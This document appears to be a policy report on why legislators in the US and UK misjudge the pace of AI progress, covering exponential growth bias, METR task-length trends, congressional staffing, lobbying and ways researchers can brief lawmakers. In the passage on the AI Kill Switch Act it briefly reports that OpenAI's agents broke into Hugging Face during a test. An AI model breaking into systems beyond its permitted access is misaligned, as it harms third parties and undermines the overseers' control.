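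In both of the later experiments, participants who had received help were also more supportive of social distancing. This is the most important result for anyone who wants to influence a government, because it suggests that correcting people's arithmetic can change which policies they support. The statistical evidence for this effect was weaker than the evidence that help changed participants' guesses, and support for staying at home in March 2020 may have been unusually easy to shift.

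Knowing about the bias doesn't protect people from it. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, gave 459 Swiss students a scenario in which a country had 974 infections, which would grow to about a million in 30 days. They described the growth in two ways and asked two kinds of question:

| Description of the growth | Median guess of cases after 30 days | Share who underestimated the cases | Share who thought a million would take too long |
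|---|---|---|---|
| 26% a day | 15,000 | 90% | 42% |
| Doubles every 3 days | 256,000 | 67% | 21% |

Under either description, students asked how long it would take to reach a million gave a median answer of 30 days, which is correct. Many of the others were far off, even if they expected most people to guess too low. The type of graph also affects estimates. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, a study with 122 participants, people underestimated growth most on ordinary graphs and less on logarithmic ones, where each doubling takes up the same height.

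Researchers who brief legislators can easily adopt the better formats by giving a doubling time instead of an annual rate, and by asking when AI will reach a given task length instead of how long its tasks will be in a given year. METR already reports doubling times. But the panel's eight-hour question asked for a year, the format that worked well in Switzerland, and the public's median answer was still 2037. The students' problem was easier because they knew the growth rate, which people forecasting AI must first estimate.

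### Does the bias explain forecasts about AI?

Writers on AI often assume that this bias also affects how people judge AI progress, but they argue by analogy. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that AI "may be another example of humanity not understanding the exponential function", and *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) draws the same lesson from a remark by the physicist Albert Bartlett. The first paper also shows how easily someone can overestimate progress. It treats a doubling of task length every seven months as a more than threefold increase in capability each year, and projects a system 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030. Task length is only one measure of capability, and Fithian found that a tenfold increase is much harder to achieve at some lengths than at others.

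The panel's forecasts contain a hint of the bias. The record for the 80% time horizon rose from close to zero when GPT-4 came out in March 2023 to 1.5 hours by April 2026, an average gain of half an hour a year. At that pace, going from 3 hours to 8 would take ten years, close to the public's median forecast of about eleven. But the same people expected the record to rise from 1.5 to 3 hours in the eight months after April 2026, much faster than a straight-line projection of past progress would predict. Someone who simply suspected that the tests overstate AI's abilities might also have forecast that the record would not reach 8 hours until 2037.

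Misjudging exponential growth doesn't explain some well-known errors by specialists. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a contest that the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt held in mid-2021, in which professional forecasters predicted scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU, a set of exam questions. They predicted too little progress, AI experts predicted even less, and a follow-up contest for 2023 produced another underestimate. But a percentage score can't keep doubling, and *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) notes that bounded measures like these can't show whether growth is exponential. The forecasters may instead have failed to foresee how much companies would spend or which methods would work.

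The evidence about officials is just as indirect. *Is my visualization better than yours?* states that both government officials and the public tended to misperceive the growth of the pandemic. In *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law* (2022), the law professors Teichman and Zamir connect the bias with late responses to pandemics and climate change. But a leader who plays down an epidemic may understand the arithmetic and be reluctant to close shops.

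Even a legislator who avoids this mistake could be wrong about AI, because the trend may change. Suppose that in the example above each doubling starts to take eight months instead of four. The time horizon would then reach about 5.7 hours after one year and 16 hours after two. After one year, the person who predicted 5 hours by adding equal steps would look almost right, and the person who predicted 16 would look alarmist. A low forecast may come from the bias or from a considered belief that progress will slow, and the number alone isn't enough to tell which.

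There are serious reasons to expect a slowdown. An exponential curve explains 98% of the variation in METR's earlier data (R² = 0.98), but *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* points out that METR's main paper compared it only with a straight line and a hyperbola, neither of which levels off. An S-shaped curve may describe the long run better, because most things that grow exponentially eventually meet a limit, as Schonger and Sele (2021) acknowledge in *Intuition and exponential growth*. For AI, one obvious limit is computing power. Computing power and time horizons both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) combined this fact with a model of AI progress to derive that the growth of time horizons must be proportional to the growth of computing power. Using OpenAI's projection of its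 own computing power, they estimated that AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability seven years later than a simple extrapolation suggests. However, their model assumes that AI cannot speed up its own development through software alone, and that possibility is the main reason to expect progress to accelerate.

### What people learn from using AI

García Martínez thinks the British parliamentarians she briefed misjudged AI's progress in large part because their experience of it was limited and unimpressive. Those who had asked ChatGPT for a speech in their style were often surprised by the result, but a decent speech gave them little sense of what AI might do next. She jokes that one robot doing a backflip conveys more than any polished pitch.

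Lack of use is a weaker explanation among policymakers in Washington. In April 2026, Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* reported a survey by the consultancy Penta Group of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff in Congress, the administration and federal agencies. Six in ten said they used AI at least once a day. The most common uses were background research (42%), writing and editing (40%) and brainstorming (34%). The share who said AI informed their perspective on a topic rose from 17% to 27% in a year, matching the shares for experts and web searches. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to use AI daily (69% to 57%) and less likely to avoid it in their daily work (5% to 13%).

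The Axios report doesn't specify which systems these people used or what they expected AI to do next. Someone could count as a daily user with either a free chatbot or a frontier model. Still, it seems unlikely that most of them tried a chatbot once and gave up.

Staffers' daily work may make AI progress hard to notice. Memos, summaries and speeches were among the first things language models could write passably, so a newer model's gains are less visible there. Better access to frontier models would not fix this unless staffers also had harder tasks to use them for.

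Using AI can also make people expect too much of it. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,691 people on tasks such as adding two numbers or naming an Olympic medalist. Participants predicted that AI would save them an average of 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5 seconds, too little to distinguish from chance. On the easiest tasks AI made them slower, largely because they had to write or paste a prompt. Yu and colleagues then randomly assigned some people to complete two tasks with AI and others to complete them alone. Those who had used AI chose it for 44.5% of the next tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone, and were more convinced that it saved time.

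Professionals make similar mistakes. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) describes a 2025 METR experiment in which experienced programmers expected AI tools to make them more than 20% faster. The tools made them 19% slower, but they still believed afterwards that they had saved time.

These experiments measured whether AI saves people time, not what it can do on its own or how fast it is improving. The same person can overrate a chatbot's help with arithmetic and underrate what an agent could do in a day. Still, the experiments count against the idea that people would judge AI correctly if they used it more. A better test would give some legislators' offices a frontier model and several long tasks, give others an ordinary chatbot, and ask both groups for dated forecasts on the same questions about AI.

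A demonstration shows what AI can do on one day, so even a very good one gives little information about how fast AI is improving. A staffer could learn more by saving a few tasks from her own work, including some too hard for today's models, and retrying them with each new model.

### Old evidence and hidden models

AI companies use their strongest models themselves before they sell them, if they sell them at all. This clearly makes outsiders underestimate what exists, but it doesn't necessarily make them underestimate the pace of improvement. Suppose that the time horizon doubles every four months and that the public always sees a model eight months after the company starts to use it. The public then sees only a quarter of the true horizon, but a year of releases still shows three doublings, as many as the company sees. People who extrapolate from those releases would get the growth rate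 right.

AI progress looks slower than it is when the delay between developing models and releasing them grows. If the delay grows from four months to eight over a year, that year's releases contain only eight months of progress, or two doublings instead of three. Secrecy can also hide a reason for the rate to change. METR needed Anthropic's internal data to find that the company's progress had sped up, which nobody could have learned by chatting with a released model.

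Research also adds a delay, because scientists have to choose a model, run the study, write it up and wait for reviewers while companies keep releasing new models. The METR experiment with programmers tested tools from early 2025. Yu and colleagues and Qi and Wang both reasonably cite it in papers from 2026, but a staffer who finds the 19% figure there could easily take it as a description of current AI. Researchers can reduce this problem with little effort by giving the model's release date next to the result.

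Benchmarks also mislead people because a test that is far too hard for current models shows almost no progress until they get close to solving it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that scores on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, rose from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024, which led many people to expect that real progress would take years. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored about 76%. Scores also flatten near the top, so a person who checks at the wrong moments can see two plateaus and miss the rapid improvement between them.

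Companies and journals reveal AI developments late. This is a fact about AI specifically, whereas most of what psychologists have shown concerns growth in general. It is unclear how much the delay lowers people's forecasts, because many people don't follow releases or benchmarks. Better information would remove this cause more directly than the others, but companies hold much of that information and have commercial reasons to keep it private.

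### Standards that move

People often stop treating a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, so they see little progress even as AI improves. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter attributed to the computer scientist Larry Tesler the idea that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet.

Sometimes, though, people are right to change the standard. In the same book, Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but it could only play chess. The sensible conclusion was that chess was a worse test of intelligence than people had thought.

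The evidence that this habit distorts views of AI is mostly anecdotal, and the habit can't explain the panel's low forecasts about software tasks. Those questions set a task length and a success rate in advance, so forecasters had to say when AI would do the work even if it no longer impressed them. Moving standards might better explain why the public's rating of AI's eventual impact barely rose in the nine months to the spring of 2026. People may have got used to what AI could do, or they may never have heard how much it had improved.

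More news about AI would not change this habit, because people would treat each new result the same way. It would help more if legislators wrote down now what an AI system would have to do by a certain date to change their minds.

### Distrust

In the first of the pandemic experiments, conservatives underestimated the growth of the virus more than liberals did. Lammers and colleagues attribute this to President Trump, who had played down the virus. If they are right, some of the underestimation came from trust in a particular speaker rather than poor arithmetic. Distrust may similarly lead people to underestimate AI, because those who describe its progress most dramatically are often selling it.

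British parliamentarians sometimes told García Martínez that technology executives were exaggerating AI to attract investment, and she considers this a fair concern. Even warnings of danger can attract investors, since a product that might escape human control must be powerful. Listeners may also have heard too many claims about exponential growth. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a historical critique, quotes OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, on "Moore's Law for everything", his shorthand for the belief that technological progress is exponential. It finds that Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft AI, sometimes treats such growth as a built-in property of technology. A legislator who becomes suspicious on hearing this may understand exponentials and have noticed that the speaker is offering a general belief about technology instead of evidence about AI.

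Many workers seem to share the suspicion. Qi and Wang cite a 2025 survey by the software company GoTo in which 62% of employees called AI significantly overhyped, while 86% said they weren't using AI tools to their full potential. The second figure is weak evidence that the employees were wrong, because GoTo's phrase "full potential" already implies that the tools have more to give. Such doubt is also not always harmful. In Qi and Wang's mathematical model, a worker who underrates AI still gets more done as it improves, though her output grows more slowly than it could. A worker who overrates AI can end up doing worse when it improves, because she puts in too little effort of her own.

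People make a mistake when they treat a claim they distrust as evidence that the opposite is true. If an executive would announce imminent superintelligence whether or not it was close, his announcement gives listeners no reason to raise or lower their estimate of how close it is. Musk's failed prediction for 2025 is a good reason to ignore his next one, but it isn't evidence about the length of tasks GPT-5 could complete.

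More information from the companies can't remove this distrust, because they are the ones under suspicion. Measurements by people who don't sell AI have a better chance, though METR still depends on companies for access to their internal data. When lawmakers raised the objection, García Martínez told them that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, had left Google to speak out, and that some employees of AI companies had been willing to give up millions of dollars in equity to do the same. This is a good answer to the charge of marketing because it shows that these people believe what they say, but their forecasts could still be wrong.

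## Why do legislatures learn about AI slowly?

Legislatures might still learn about AI slowly even if every legislator understood compound growth, used the newest models and trusted METR's measurements. Members depend on a few busy staffers, and a member who masters the subject may not sit on the committee that controls it.

### Few staff and no technology office

US law allows a member of the House of Representatives to employ up to 18 permanent staff. They serve a district of about 760,000 people, and many help constituents deal with federal agencies or manage the member's schedule. Only a few work on legislation, and the one who covers AI usually covers several other subjects. British MPs have smaller teams, and legislators in many US states have no full-time staff of their own. Yet Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* counts 1,346 AI bills that state legislators introduced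 in 2026.

The bills can also be long. The draft Great American AI Act, a framework for frontier models that two House members released in June 2026, is nearly 270 pages long. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that trains conservative staffers, says people in Congress increasingly come to him because "my boss wants to do something on AI," with no further instructions.

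Congress used to have its own technology experts. In 1972 it created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which produced about 750 reports in 23 years. Committee chairs requested the reports, and a board of twelve legislators, split evenly between the parties, had to approve them. Some reports were quick answers, while others were analyses that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. In 1995 a new Republican majority closed the office as part of Newt Gingrich's push for smaller government. The office had cost $22 million a year, or about $45 million in today's money.

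The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, set up a team in 2019 to take on OTA's old mission. The team has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, calls it "better than nothing" but not a full replacement. Zach Graves, a colleague of Hammond's, thinks a new OTA would cost closer to $100 million a year. Lobbying firms earned more than that from AI work in 2025, almost $130 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Congress could easily afford the office, but voters often assume Congress already has too many staff, and few politicians want to challenge that belief.

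A new Office of Technology Assessment could tell legislators promptly when a new model had exceeded experts' forecasts, and it would have no product to sell. But it wouldn't necessarily make legislators good forecasters. It would hire the kind of experts who answered the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys, and their forecasts for technical benchmarks were often too low.

The UK has had such an office since 1989. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology writes short briefings for both Houses, which outside experts review. Germany kept its equivalent too, and published a parliamentary study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT's launch. The British office doesn't seem to have solved the problem, since most of the parliamentarians García Martínez briefed were only somewhat familiar with AI. Its briefings help only the members who read them. British MPs have less need of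 such an office, because civil servants develop most policy, and the government's AI Security Institute can pay experts more than normal civil-service rates. But those experts work for ministers, so an MP who wants to challenge a minister on AI can't simply ask them for help.

### Waiting for another committee

In September 2026, a Democrat gave Axios an unusually frank reason for not studying AI. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) identifies the lawmaker only as a ranking member (the most senior minority-party member of a committee). The lawmaker supported a select committee on AI (a special panel for that subject) because "it would be a waste" for staff to learn about AI extensively when the panel could "do that work for me."

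It makes sense for a single office to leave AI to others. A staffer who spends three months on frontier models has three months less for the committee's own bills, and she may never use what she learned if another panel takes over AI. Congress handles most subjects by relying on specialists. Few members understand crop insurance, and the rest follow colleagues on the agriculture committees. But nobody has yet been willing to give AI to one committee, so members have no specialist panel to follow.

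Several committees deal with AI. The House Homeland Security Committee has a bill that would let the government order an AI system's shutdown, the House Science Committee oversees federal research agencies, and in December the Senate Banking Committee questioned the head of Nvidia, which makes AI chips. A lobbyist quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) compares AI to semiconductors, telecoms, defence procurement and social media "all at the same time." A staffer on one of these committees could learn her part of the subject well without ever having a reason to ask how quickly the models are improving.

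A select committee would bring some of this together, but it would take hearings and attention away from the existing committee chairs. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against the idea to protect their jurisdiction. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker of the House in January, had not ruled it out in October. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democrats' leader, hasn't taken a public position. According to National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026), the House will formally decide in the rules it adopts in January.

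Even if the panel is created, it may not save the ranking member much work. Select committees can usually hold hearings and make recommendations, but the permanent committees normally control the bills. The member's staff would still have to judge the panel's proposals without having studied the subject.

### Lobbyists and election money

A staffer with a day to find out how an export rule would affect chip sales may get the quickest and most detailed answer from Nvidia. Hammond points out that Nvidia has many chip experts, but that its revenue depends on the rule. Kosar thinks legislators need someone independent to help them "understand what they're not being told."

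Tanglis and O'Grady (2026), in *Generative Influence*, searched federal disclosure forms for lobbying on AI, data centers and autonomous vehicles:

| Year | Lobbyists who reported work on these issues | Share of all federal lobbyists |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,332 | 11% |
| 2023 | 2,210 | 17% |
| 2024 | 3,101 | 24% |
| 2025 | 3,570 | 26% |

The 2025 figure works out to nearly seven lobbyists for every member of Congress. When Tanglis and O'Grady counted each lobbyist once per client, companies and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the total. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most lobbyists, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55.

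These numbers are a poor guide to how much lawmakers hear about frontier models. The count includes any lobbyist who mentioned AI at least once in a year, so someone who asks about AI in hospital billing counts as much as someone who discusses the control of superintelligence. Only about 30% of the lobbyists counted worked for software and services companies. The count also leaves out a lobbyist who wrote only "energy infrastructure" on the form, even if the conversation was about data centers.

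Tanglis and O'Grady work for Public Citizen, an advocacy group that wants more regulation, and claim that the surge in lobbying has "effectively throttled" it, but a count of lobbyists can't establish this. As Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* notes, Congress also has a history of stalling on privacy and social media, so it might have been slow on AI anyway.

The companies closest to frontier AI also have a large lobbying presence. Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists for Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress. In the second quarter, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), Meta spent $5.99 million, Google $3.57 million, Microsoft $2.69 million, Anthropic nearly $2 million and OpenAI $1.2 million. These totals cover all of the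 companies' lobbying, including Meta's on children's online safety. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports that Anthropic's spending rose to $2.11 million in the third quarter and OpenAI's to $1.53 million, a record for each.

Lobbying is more likely to affect which questions legislators think about than to make them underestimate AI. A company that sells AI has little reason to call it weak, and some of the lobbying concerns the most capable systems. Anthropic's lobbyists discussed AI safety standards, and OpenAI's discussed cybersecurity tests for its most advanced models. But while companies pay people to explain tax rules, chip exports and the supply of electricity, few would pay someone to explain why METR's estimate for one model ranged from 5 to 66 hours.

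AI companies' executives and investors also spend heavily on elections, mostly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, began in August 2025 and favours faster deployment of AI and uniform national rules. Its rival, Public First, favours tighter regulation and has received $1 million from Anthropic's CEO Dario Amodei. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries.

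They spent $21.3 million of that on one candidate, Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had written AI safety rules and was running for Congress. The groups that supported him spent more than those that opposed him, but he lost the Democratic primary 39% to 35%. A legislator who followed that race could reasonably conclude that becoming known for AI expertise attracts wealthy opponents as well as wealthy supporters.

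Both supporters and opponents of AI regulation have put money into US elections. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* relays figures from CNBC, which counted about $39 million from groups that want stronger safeguards and $34 million from Leading the Future's network. An advocate of regulation who told Infobae that all the money was on the side of having no rules was therefore wrong about elections. Candidates backed by the industry did not reliably win. According to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed in November lost. It was a bad year for Republicans generally, so their defeats are weak evidence of how much the money helped.

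### China, data centers and the calendar

Legislators can also pay attention to AI without learning much about what it can do, most clearly when the issue is data centers. Lau and colleagues cite an exit poll in which most voters said that AI and data centers had strongly influenced how they voted. In a CNBC survey, 63% of registered voters said they would oppose an AI data center within 10 miles of their home. A member who responds to these voters will learn about power lines and electricity bills, but could still know nothing about the models that run in the data centers.

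Competition with China and economic growth are arguments against regulation that matter most to people who expect AI to be powerful. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that if Congress raced to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China," according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. Representative Tom McClintock, a Republican, told the news outlet NOTUS that AI offered "a quantum leap in the quality of life for all mankind," and wanted as little government involvement as possible. Neither man seems to think AI is weak, so a researcher who gave them a higher estimate of its abilities might strengthen their case against regulation.

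Elections limit the time legislators have to learn about AI and act on it. House members face voters every two years. In September 2026, dozens of members called for action on AI after a researcher resigned, but the House had four days in session left before the election and a six-week recess ahead. Many Democrats were already talking about what they would do in 2027. Bills that haven't passed expire when a new Congress begins, so their sponsors have to introduce them again and persuade new colleagues.

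A Congress lasts two years, which is a long time on METR's chart. If the 50% time horizon kept doubling every 131 days, it would grow over one Congress by a factor of

2^(730/131) ≈ 48.

Even at half that pace, it would grow about sevenfold, so a member who had an excellent briefing in the first month would need another before voting.

### How AI became a party issue

Congress was less divided over AI a few years ago. In 2024, House leaders appointed a task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats, which published a 253-page report with 85 recommendations by the end of the year. NOTUS has since classified the views of 256 members based on their public statements and the bills they supported. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were generally positive about AI, and nearly 60% of the Democrats were generally critical. In each party, less than 15% held the opposite view.

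The categories are subjective, and members tried to influence them. After the journalist asked offices to check their classification, anxious staffers called to say that their boss's views were more nuanced, and about a dozen Democrats moved from "critical" to "mixed". The change may reflect how these Democrats want to be seen more than what they think. It is hard to find out what members have learned about AI when their offices treat the question as a matter of political branding.

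Schiff's study of state legislatures helps explain how the division grew. In December 2021, before ChatGPT was released, the researchers emailed 7,355 legislators, and 129 offices answered their survey. Of those, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. The parties differed much more over who should do the work. Support for increasing the government's capacity and expertise in AI was about 31 percentage points lower among Republicans, who also ranked private companies much higher as voices to listen to. The response rate of about 2% makes the exact numbers unreliable, but if the gap is real, even a proposal to hire neutral experts can start a party dispute.

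The study also follows AI laws in three states:

| Law | Main requirement | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019: predicting a defendant's risk before trial | Public access to documents about the software | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019: AI in job interviews | Employers tell applicants and get their consent | Bipartisan |
| Illinois, 2021: amendment to the hiring law | Some employers report applicants' race | Some Republicans opposed |
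| Colorado, 2021: insurance pricing | Insurers test their systems and report the results | Party line |
| Colorado, 2022: facial recognition | Police and public schools pause new purchases | Bipartisan |

The Idaho bill originally required proof that the software was free of bias. Some legislators denied that there was any racial bias to fix, so the sponsor dropped that requirement and kept the one about transparency. He had help from the American Bail Coalition, a trade group for companies that insure bail. Legislators therefore learned about a real problem with opaque algorithms partly from an industry whose business the software threatened.

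No academics testified on Colorado's insurance pricing bill. A year later, six academics testified or submitted evidence on a facial recognition bill, all in favour of restrictions, and some of the Republicans who had strongly opposed the insurance law supported this one. The second bill might have won Republican votes without the academics, because it covered police and schools instead of private insurers and only two witnesses opposed it. The study also looked only at bills that became law, so it left out any that failed because of party conflict.

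Schiff finds that agreement was easiest while AI was new and the proposals were vague. Detailed proposals give legislators more to disagree about, which is a problem for anyone who wants them to learn more. Representative Zoe Lofgren, who is likely to chair the House Science Committee, hopes to pass bipartisan AI legislation, but she told FedScoop that politicization might make this trickier (*House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'*).

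### The case for taking time

Some of this slowness is useful. In 2025, House Republicans proposed blocking most state and local AI regulation for ten years, but the Senate rejected the proposal 99 to 1. Without a second chamber, the House could have imposed a ten-year rule on a technology that was changing every few months.

The shutdown bill in the House Homeland Security Committee is another reason to take time. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026), the bill covers incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and systems that a company offers to others. The breach began during a test of a model that OpenAI hadn't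 released, so the bill may not cover the best-known example of the problem it addresses. The sponsors probably started drafting before the breach. A committee can find this sort of gap if it has time and a few people who understand how companies test models.

Other members may have heard the warnings, understood them and disagreed. The ranking member who wanted to leave AI to a select committee said of the researcher who had resigned, "I think he's wrong," and added that extreme predictions usually damage a person's credibility. It is hard to know how much weight to give this opinion, since the member didn't want staff to spend much time on the subject.

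Lieu and Jay Obernolte are better examples of informed disagreement. Lieu, a Democrat, studied computer science, and Obernolte, a Republican, has a master's degree in artificial intelligence. They led the 2024 task force together. Obernolte's current bill would stop states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for AI developers, while Lieu wants states to be free to go further than the federal government. More evidence about AI's capabilities might change how urgently each wants to act, but it wouldn't settle how much power states should have.

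The need to legislate carefully is no reason for members to put off learning about AI, because they also need to understand it to reject a bad bill. Congress learned something about AI fairly quickly once its leaders assigned 24 members to the task force, which finished its report within a year. Legislation took longer. Lieu and Obernolte introduced a bill combining more than 20 earlier proposals in April 2026, about sixteen months after the report, and in November it still hadn't become law.

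## How can a researcher's warning reach a legislator?

A researcher who thinks Congress underestimates AI can write an email to her representative in ten minutes. The most likely result is a polite reply some weeks later that doesn't address anything she wrote. Other routes give her a better chance of reaching someone with power over a bill, but they take more time, require an invitation, or put her job and savings at risk.

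### One email in a congressional office

Suppose a researcher in Ohio who tests frontier models writes to her representative. She says that the programming tasks AI can complete have been doubling in length every few months, and that Congress should require independent tests of the strongest models. The form on the representative's website asks for her address because congressional offices answer their own constituents and by custom leave everyone else to their own members. At this stage, her address therefore matters more than her expertise. Many of the people who build frontier models live around San Francisco, and a committee chair from another state has no obligation to reply to them.

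A researcher's message to a legislator goes into the office's correspondence system, software that groups letters, emails and calls by topic so that staff can answer similar ones together. If 400 people have written to oppose a data center and an intern files her email with theirs, she may get the same reply they do, about electricity bills rather than her warning.

The next person to read the researcher's message is usually a legislative correspondent, a junior staffer who drafts replies. If the office already has an approved letter on AI, he sends her that. If it doesn't, he writes one, and the legislative assistant who covers technology checks it. The member may see only a regular count of messages by topic, perhaps with a few samples. A message from a professional AI tester adds the same amount to that count as one from someone with no expertise.

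If the legislative correspondent who reads a researcher's email notices that she knows something the office needs, he can forward it to the legislative assistant, who may call her and use what she says in a memo to the member before a vote. She can make this more likely by putting her job and her request in the first two lines, and by naming a bill. If she names no bill, the assistant may agree with her but have nothing to act on. She can also phone the office, ask who covers technology, and write to that person directly.

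Few legislators read much of their own mail, but a large number of messages can still get their attention because it shows that voters care. ControlAI, a British campaign group, has an online tool that helps people email their MPs, and its staff think these emails made MPs more willing to engage. MPs can learn from these emails how many constituents are worried, but not whether the worry is justified.

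### Meetings and private briefings

In a meeting, the researcher can find out what the other person has misunderstood. In the US, she will usually get half an hour with a legislative assistant, who decides whether to tell the legislator about the meeting. The assistant needs a short summary to keep and a request the legislator could act on, such as a change to a bill or a question for a hearing. Many such meetings have no effect because the office has no bill on the subject, or because the assistant leaves for another job and her replacement has never heard of the researcher.

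People in these meetings may not know even basic facts. García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, quotes an advocate who writes as Mass_Driver and who met congressional offices in late 2024 and early 2025. People in at least five offices, including some Judiciary Committee members' offices, were very surprised that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers. One representative didn't know that people can't simply read a language model's reasoning from its inner workings. The director of a member's local office asked for material explaining what a data center is. These are one advocate's anecdotes, but they suggest that researchers should assume very little prior knowledge at a first meeting.

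British parliamentarians are easier to meet in person. Between September 2024 and February 2026, García Martínez gave 140 introductory briefings for ControlAI, 126 to parliamentarians and only 14 to staffers alone. British members often have teams of two to five people, so there are fewer staffers to meet instead. But her count includes only meetings that took place, so it can't show how many requests failed.

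ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament when it began. It wrote to as many members as it could and asked those it met to support a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The first ten supporters were the hardest to get, and the next thirty or forty came steadily as the briefings continued. After that, supporters began to introduce their colleagues, and meetings became easier to arrange. A member who agrees to meet at a trusted colleague's suggestion knows that the colleague takes the subject seriously, but hasn't yet checked the warning itself.

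Those who control access can also give bad advice. Several staffers and MPs told ControlAI that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". According to García Martínez, more than 100 parliamentarians had signed one by February 2026. She learned more from a parliamentarian who interrupted her to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?", and she now explains earlier in the conversation what a member can do. A university researcher who comes only to present her results may have no answer.

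Organisations can arrange briefings for many members at once. In November 2026, a group of House members from both parties launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. A caucus is an informal group that any interested member can join, and it cannot advance a bill. Lau and colleagues report that this one already has more than two dozen members. It plans to respond quickly when an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, using its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to find out what happened. A researcher who wants to help during the next incident should get to know one of these members beforehand, because members will have little time then to look for new experts.

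AI companies have an advantage in reaching legislators because they can send people to Washington all year and offer briefings before anyone asks. Transformer notes that these briefings fill a gap in Congress's technical knowledge. Many of the people who understand frontier models best work for these companies, so a staffer who refuses every company briefing would learn less.

### Evidence and testimony

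A researcher who wants a warning on the public record can submit written evidence. When a UK select committee opens an inquiry, it publishes questions and a deadline, and anyone may respond. Committee staff read the submissions and summarise them for the members. The committee may publish a submission, cite it in its report or invite the writer to speak. It can easily leave out a submission that doesn't answer its questions, even one that raises a more important issue.

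Parliamentary privilege gives written evidence unusual legal protection. Once a committee accepts the evidence, a company can't sue the researcher over what it contains. The usual obstacle comes later, when the government responds to the committee's report by saying only that it will keep the matter under review.

A researcher needs an invitation to testify in Congress. The committee chair's staff choose most of the witnesses, and the minority party normally gets to choose at least one. Staffers usually talk to a possible witness beforehand to find out how clearly she speaks and what she will say about the bill. They are more likely to think of someone who has already helped them, so a meeting that seemed to achieve nothing can lead to an invitation a year later.

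The chosen witness submits a written statement and usually has five minutes to summarise it. Members then take turns questioning the panel, often for five minutes each. Many attend only for their own turn, so they may learn what the witness said from a staffer's notes or a video clip. Members also use their questions to make their own points. If a witness gives a careful range of dates for when AI will reach some ability, one member may quote the earliest date and another the latest.

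Committees will choose different witnesses after January 2027, when Democrats take over the committees in both chambers. Researchers who know only the Republican committee staff will lose some of their access. According to Lau and colleagues, incoming chairs have promised investigations of AI companies, and the watchdog Tech Oversight Project has urged them to question technology executives. Hearings with chief executives get more attention than hearings with researchers, but executives have more reason to protect their companies. Researchers could still help the staff write the questions, which is less visible than testifying but may do more to expose weak answers.

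### Working inside, and official advice

A researcher can bypass most gatekeepers by joining a legislator's staff through a fellowship. TechCongress places technologists in members' offices, and the Horizon Fellowship places specialists in Congress and federal agencies. Fellows usually serve for about a year and earn less than they would at an AI company. The office gains someone who can read a new technical paper and explain it to staff the same day.

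A researcher needs the programme's staff to choose her as a fellow and a member's office to take her. She then works for the member, and may have to draft a speech against a bill she considers essential if the member opposes it. When her year ends, the office may lose much of what it has learned.

Other programmes teach people who already work in government. The Foundation for American Innovation co-sponsors a network for senior policymakers, with dinners, expert sessions and trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. Stanford HAI runs an annual boot camp for congressional staffers. A researcher who teaches at one of these can reach many offices in a day without changing jobs.

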